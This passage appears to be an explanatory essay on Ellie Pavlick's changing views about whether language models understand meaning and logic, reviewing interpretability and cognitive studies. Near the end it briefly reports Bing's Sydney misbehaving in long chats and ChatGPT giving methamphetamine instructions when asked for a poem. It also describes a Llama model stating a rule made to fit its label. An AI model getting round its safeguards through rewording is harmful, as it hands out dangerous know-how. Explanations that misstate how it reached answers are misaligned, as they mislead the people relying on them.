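Still, this study provides causal evidence, which the BERT study did not. The researchers changed the model's state in a way that should have produced a particular word, and it often did. They also tested the effect of removing feed-forward networks instead of inserting a vector. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, removing 24 of these networks lowered accuracy on questions about the colours of objects by 73% when the model had to capitalise its answer, but by only 17% when it could copy the answer straight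 from the prompt. So these networks matter much more for some tasks than for others. The study doesn't show that GPT-2 understands what a capital city is, because the model could perform the one reusable step the researchers found without knowing anything about governments.

### Can models keep track of who did what to whom?

Adding vectors does not capture word order. If the representation of "cats chase dogs" were just *cats* + *chase* + *dogs*, it would be the same as that of "dogs chase cats". Lovering and Pavlick's tests for concepts did not address this problem.

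In October 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* reported on work by the linguist Tom McCoy, who had built HANS with Pavlick and Tal Linzen. McCoy compared the way models grasp symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a picture only when you step back. The study appears to be *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). Despite the headline, the paper doesn't compare models with people, and it says its results don't support strong claims about the brain.

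The paper borrows an idea from cognitive science. Each word has a vector *f*, and each position in the sentence, such as subject or object, has a vector *r*. To say that cats are the subject, you multiply every number in the vector for "cats" by every number in the vector for "subject". This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗. You then add up the results for all the words and apply a linear transformation, *W* and *b*:

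representation = *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*.

The two sentences about cats and dogs now get different representations. Nobody built this equation into LLMs, but training might have led them to something similar.

McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to the internal states of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar. They then replaced the model's representations of each problem, at every layer, with the ones the equation produced. If the equation had missed something important, the model should have started making mistakes. With the best choice of positions, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

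They also edited single words. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the part for "polite" describing the object and added a part for "polite" describing the subject. If the edit worked, the model would behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In tests that moved an adjective like this, it did so 98% of the time. The average over 31 kinds of edit, across all six tasks, was 90.3%. Edits that followed word order but not sentence structure mostly failed, so the method wasn't just changing the positions of words.

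This is the best evidence here against critics who say that neural networks can't have symbolic structure. It is causal, covers the cases where order matters, and extends well beyond one kind of fact. The equation also usually predicted combinations that the researchers had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as a subject, though this failed for GPT-OSS in arithmetic. If the model had stored "scientist as subject" as a separate item, the equation couldn't have predicted it from the other combinations.

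However, McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks closely approximate symbol systems but don't fully qualify as them, and they count the failed edits as evidence for this. Some of those edits may have failed because the equation described the model slightly wrong, not because the model falls short of being a symbol system. The researchers also had to guess in advance which positions mattered, and they tested simple, artificial problems. On longer sentences, the representations that seven LLMs built at the full stop reflected word order better than grammar.

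Earlier studies found that networks trained to work out what sentences mean often made mistakes with familiar words in new positions. A network trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject might fail when the word was an object, which is odd if the network represents words and positions separately. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build these separate representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. If so, finding symbolic structure inside a model doesn't guarantee that the model can handle new combinations, as symbolic systems are supposed to.

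Today's LLMs can interpret text full of unfamiliar words, though. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in texts with nonsense. A model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". This behavioural evidence doesn't show which internal process recovered the meaning, but a model that ignored structure could hardly have done it.

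### Do brains do it the same way?

PsyPost reported one study under the headline "Human brains track who did what to whom in ways AI language models don't" (Dolan, 2026). In that study, *When word order matters* (2025, revised 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned 30 people's brains while each read 108 sentences. Many of the sentences used nearly the same words in different roles. For example, a cameraman might bring equipment to a director in one sentence, and the director might bring it to the cameraman in another.

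For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a language model's two representations were, then tested whether these measures correlated across pairs. On the 918 pairs that shared many words, the average correlation for five language models was −0.045. The correlation was −0.204 for an average of word meanings, which ignores word order, and 0.070 for a hybrid system that gave each role its own vector. The language models' representations of sentences with swapped roles were too similar.

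Even the best of these correlations is tiny, and there are other reasons for caution. People's own ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain data either, so a poor match with the scans isn't a reliable sign that a system is unlike people. A reviewer whose comments appear with *When word order matters* notes that one of the language models beat every other system when all the sentence pairs were counted, and that the results sometimes changed sign with a different measure of similarity. The hybrid system also got its role labels from GPT-4, which must therefore have been fairly good at telling who did what to whom.

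Fodor and colleagues don't claim that language models lack this information. They say that the models don't use it to build a representation of the whole sentence like the brain's. That is compatible with what McCoy and colleagues found. In their equation, before the linear transformation, the difference between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" is

(*cats* − *dogs*) ⊗ (*subject* − *object*).

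If the vectors for "subject" and "object" are similar, this difference is small, and the two sentences look almost the same on an overall measure of similarity. But later layers can still use the difference, so a model could get the roles right while representing sentences quite differently from a brain. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different models and sentences.

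The difference matters for Pavlick's question of whether LLMs can serve as models of human understanding, since a good model would have to organise the information in roughly the way people do. Linguists can learn from LLMs without settling that question. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reject both the view that LLMs don't really learn language and the view that their success makes linguistic theory unnecessary. McCoy's study is a good example of why the second view is wrong, since the researchers needed a theory of subjects and objects to know what to look for.

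## How have her views changed as the models improved?

Pavlick has most clearly changed her mind about whether a model needs experience of the world to learn meaning. In March 2023, she told Brain Inspired that five years earlier she would have said embodied interaction was definitely "the missing ingredient". By 2023 she was unsure, and thought a model might learn the right structure from text and connect it to the world afterwards.

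### Why she stopped insisting on a body

Her views changed gradually. In May 2022, she told Potts and Alic that she didn't know whether a system needed a physical robot, but she still thought it had to be an agent that could act and interact. Practical problems had already pushed her lab towards simulation. She had hoped to use robots to study verbs like "give", but the ones she had couldn't hand things over, though they could pick them up.

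In one simulation, her group trained a model without any language to predict where objects would move next in a three-dimensional scene, much as an LLM predicts the next word. Probes of its internal states could distinguish many of about 20 verbs, and the training helped with pairs such as "roll" and "slide". "Drop" and "fall" were harder, perhaps because the model had no sense of an object being held. In separate work that she described to Brain Inspired, models trained only on images didn't distinguish bunnies from squirrels, while models that also had language did. These results suggest that some concepts can come from watching the world and others from words, but they don't show whether text alone is enough.

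Her arguments in 2023 were partly philosophical. She argued that people can have the concept of Greece without having been there or seen a picture of it, because other people told them about it. This helps the case for text-only models less than it seems to, because someone who reads about Greece already knows what seas and hills are like, and a model doesn't. Her better argument turned a conviction into a hypothesis, because researchers can test whether the structure learned from text matches the structure learned from experience, as she and Patel tried to do with colours.

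Pavlick told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that her moments of surprise came before ChatGPT, in 2018 and 2019, with ELMo and BERT. When an interviewer asked whether LLMs had changed her view of the nature of language, she said no, because she had never thought language was that special. The description of her February 2026 episode of the Artificiality Institute's *Stay Human* podcast attributes the phrase "paradigm shift" to her. This may not be a new opinion, since she already thought years earlier that research had reached a turning point.

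Her doubts about benchmarks were also fairly new. She told Brain Inspired that a couple of years earlier she would have called a standard set of criteria the main goal. But models kept beating hard benchmarks, and nobody was willing to conclude that they were at human level.

### "The bones look kind of good"

Some of her other apparent changes depend on whom she was talking to. In 2022, Potts asked how she would convince a smart sceptic that the field deserved its self-praise. Pavlick said she usually argued the opposite side, telling enthusiasts that models might be passing tests with tricks. But she had become more impressed, and thought the models were using fewer tricks. Her lab, which she described as mostly sceptics, kept looking for faults and finding better structure than it expected.

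Her favourite example was a study from the group of interpretability researcher Yonatan Belinkov. The researchers edited some of a GPT model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked where to have lunch after visiting the tower, the model recommended restaurants in Rome. If the edit had affected only one memorised sentence, the model would still have recommended restaurants in Paris.

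In 2022, Pavlick was both impressed and wary. When Potts suggested that the field had stopped building a tall ladder to the moon and had discovered rockets, she wanted to agree, but she was afraid that in two years people would call her "the idiot who declared mission accomplished". Her statement to Quanta Magazine in 2024 that models were not at human level therefore doesn't necessarily mean she had become more pessimistic. She also hasn't started taking sides. In 2023 she said any scientist should admit that nobody could yet say whether the models were human-like, and in 2026 she was still recommending that both fanboys and curmudgeons accept not knowing.

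She was also cautious about scale. In 2022, she said she would be a bad scientist if she looked at the data and denied that bigger models were better, but she expected the benefits to shrink somewhere in the trillions of parameters. The first of her two arguments was that a human brain is arguably about the size of GPT-3, so nobody should need trillions. This comparison is misleading because the 90 billion figure Potts supplied is roughly the number of neurons in a brain. A network's parameters are more like the connections between neurons, and a typical neuron has thousands of those, so by that count a brain is far bigger than GPT-3.

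Her second argument was that a model with too many parameters is under little pressure to learn abstractions. She immediately pointed out the argument's weakness, that existing models already had more parameters than they should need. A year later, when asked on Brain Inspired whether scale would fix the models' problems with logic, she said she didn't know.

### None of the rats ate the food

Those problems seemed serious in March 2023, when Pavlick called the models' logical reasoning "very, very poor". She described unpublished work with Roman Feiman, a cognitive scientist at Brown, and Alyssa Loo, then an undergraduate. They gave models a sentence in which scientists saw that none of the rats ate the food, then had them fill in the blank in a continuation about how many of the rats liked the food. The models readily chose "some" or "all".

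Pavlick called this a straight-up contradiction. The example as she told it isn't quite one, because a rat can like food without being hungry, but it is a strange thing to write after that sentence. She said people are very good at avoiding such mistakes. She put the chance that models would learn abstract logical structure at about 50-50.

The leading LLMs' scores in advanced mathematics show that her description of the models' ability is now out of date. Her 50-50 estimate was about whether a model has, for example, one internal representation of "none" that works the same way for rats, planets and prime numbers. That is harder to observe, because a model might instead have many partial routines that together give the right answer nearly every time, and its scores would look much the same.

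### What does "wudsy" mean?

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave models a task from an earlier experiment with people. The learner sees small sets of objects of different shapes, colours and sizes and has to work out what a made-up word such as "wudsy" means. After each set, the learner finds out which objects were wudsy. The models got written descriptions of the objects instead of pictures.

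Of the 112 rules, 34 can be stated in logic using only "and", "or" and "not", such as "blue or small". The other 78 depend on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object", and require quantifiers, which are words like "all" and "some". Each rule came with about 75 objects to label.

The researchers tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier. Two of the best did about as well as people. These are the average scores on the last quarter of the objects, when the learner had seen the most evidence:

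| Learner | Rules using "and", "or", "not" | Rules needing quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

A good score could still come from a shortcut, so the researchers also asked GPT-4 to state its rule. On the simpler rules, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. But its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of the simpler rules and for none of the others. It never used a quantifier in a final rule. When the true rule was "same color as another object", GPT-4 instead listed large circles, medium triangles, and small circles that aren't green.

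Next, the researchers compared how learning progressed in Gemma and in people. They trained Gemma further on people's answers, then gave it new lists of objects. For each object, they compared the probability Gemma gave to "true" with the share of people who had called the object wudsy. Gemma's probabilities accounted for about 85% of the variation in people's answers (*R*² = 0.848). This was a better fit than the best existing model of the task, which has logical operators built in and searches for likely rules. When the researchers trained Gemma on the correct answers instead, it made fewer mistakes but *R*² was only 0.576, so the close match didn't come just from getting the rules right.

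To check whether Gemma had learned a separate trick for each rule, the researchers left 20 rules out of the training. The fit on those rules was about as good as before. But the training didn't help with a rule about the majority colour, which used a logical element that none of the training rules had. We would expect both results if Gemma had learned something about the logical parts that the rules share.

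The paper concludes that LLMs "can learn and deploy human-like logical concepts", a much stronger claim than 50-50 odds. The Debrief reported that the Journal of Memory and Language had accepted the paper for February 2026. The results are a good reason for Pavlick to have become more confident about "and", "or" and "not", but they hardly help with quantifiers, which the rats sentence tested. Loo and colleagues suggest that the task may not lead even people to think in quantifiers, so GPT-4's failure to use them doesn't show that it lacks them.

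The study also doesn't establish how GPT-4 reaches its answers. Loo and colleagues can't tell whether the "or" in GPT-4's "large or blue" is the "or" of formal logic or something close to it. They take the 96.3% agreement between GPT-4's stated rules and its labels as a sign that both come from the same internal representation. But they asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labeling the objects, so it could have based its labels on the rule it had just written.

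An unfinished paper from Brown, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), reversed the order and examined the internal state of a small Llama model. For the two rules it reports on, altering that state often changed the label, but the stated rule never changed with it. When the researchers swapped the label the model had just written, for example from "true" to "false", the stated rule changed about 90% of the time. The model seems to have produced a rule to fit the label.

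These results are preliminary, and small models did badly when they had to label objects and state a rule together, so GPT-4 may well work differently. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model's stated rule produced its labels. Loo and colleagues expect the best evidence about logical operators to come from studying the models' internals.

### Will researchers understand the models by 2033?

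In March 2023, Pavlick guessed that researchers would need more than five but less than ten years to understand deeply how the models work, though she admitted she had made the numbers up. She expected researchers to be able to say, with some rigour, which kinds of problems the models can solve, even if their understanding was imperfect. She also thought they would understand LLMs much faster than the brain, because LLMs are probably simpler.

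By April 2024 she was stressing the tools more than the answers. She told Quanta Magazine that the work needed over the next ten years was "not very sexy", because researchers first had to develop sound methods for finding representations. Her example was research on whether a model completes "John gave a drink to" with "John" or "Mary". She thought the problem was boring but the tools for describing it were essential. She said it was too soon for big breakthroughs, though people would keep announcing them. She didn't say that she was revising her earlier forecast of deep understanding by 2033, although ten years of building tools would last until 2034. Both figures were rough.

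*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, suggests that the field is still building its tools. They write that methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' abilities, and that the gap may widen as models grow. By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. But the standards for judging proposed explanations are still evolving, and the survey offers a framework for evaluating them.

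Pavlick's forecast can't be proved wrong before 2033, but it looks optimistic. As she said in 2024, the models keep changing. Researchers would learn a lot about neural networks from a complete explanation of GPT-2, but they couldn't use it to work out what the newest model can do. But researchers have also begun to automate interpretability, which could make the work much faster than it was when she made her guess.

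### What she thinks is at stake

Pavlick told Brain Inspired that a major limitation of LLMs is that nobody understands them well enough even to know how many risks there are. Engineers can't guarantee what a model will do in a new situation. They mostly assume that a model that hasn't made a certain error before won't make it later. She pointed out that they are judging by similarity, which is what people accuse neural networks of doing.

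Her example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. She thought its makers had probably tested it only in short, search-like chats of about ten minutes. It started behaving bizarrely when someone did "psychotherapy on it for two hours." ChatGPT at first refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but would do so in a poem, though to a person these are obviously the same request. Without knowing how a model represents requests, engineers can't tell in advance which changes of wording will get around its rules.

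To make a model safe, researchers need to know how it works, even if it works nothing like a person. Human-likeness matters to Pavlick when she wants to learn about human minds. She told Jibilian, in an undated interview for Ocean State Media, that one of the most common reasons for looking inside the models is to find out whether they give their answers for the right reasons.

We trust many things without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain it, because they had seen what it did in patients. That approach works when the tests resemble the eventual use, but people constantly use chatbots in ways nobody tested. Still, a partial explanation can also mislead. Barez and colleagues count false confidence among the risks of interpretability, and say it isn't clear that current methods can deal with the most serious failures.

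By 2025, Pavlick was also worried about how fast companies were releasing the models. She told Quanta Magazine in May that the pace, driven by economics, had surprised her more than the technology. She expected a few avoidable "oh crap" moments. Products that look different often use much the same technology, so one glitch or attack could affect many of them at once. She admitted that this fear might be overblown, since many systems also share the core of the Linux operating system, which is quite safe. But programmers understand Linux in a way that nobody understands LLMs.

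She also worried about scams and the resulting loss of trust, and had started doubting news stories and images she hadn't seen in the mainstream media. In *Balancing the Risk and Reward of AI*, an April 2025 podcast episode from the Information Security Forum, she said she would hesitate to replace a lot of people with AI quickly. She said organisations felt they had to decide at once, without the information they needed.

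She told Quanta Magazine that the potential value of these systems "far outweighs the costs". She didn't say how she had weighed them, and her conclusion may partly reflect her temperament, since she calls herself an optimist. In 2023 she was just as hopeful that chatbots would write routine reports and leave people more time for harder thinking.

Pavlick can work on these worries directly at ARIA, the institute she directs with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Its first subject is mental health. Conversations about mental health can be long, personal and hard to predict, so they are much more like the two-hour conversation that destabilized Sydney than the ten-minute chats that came before it.
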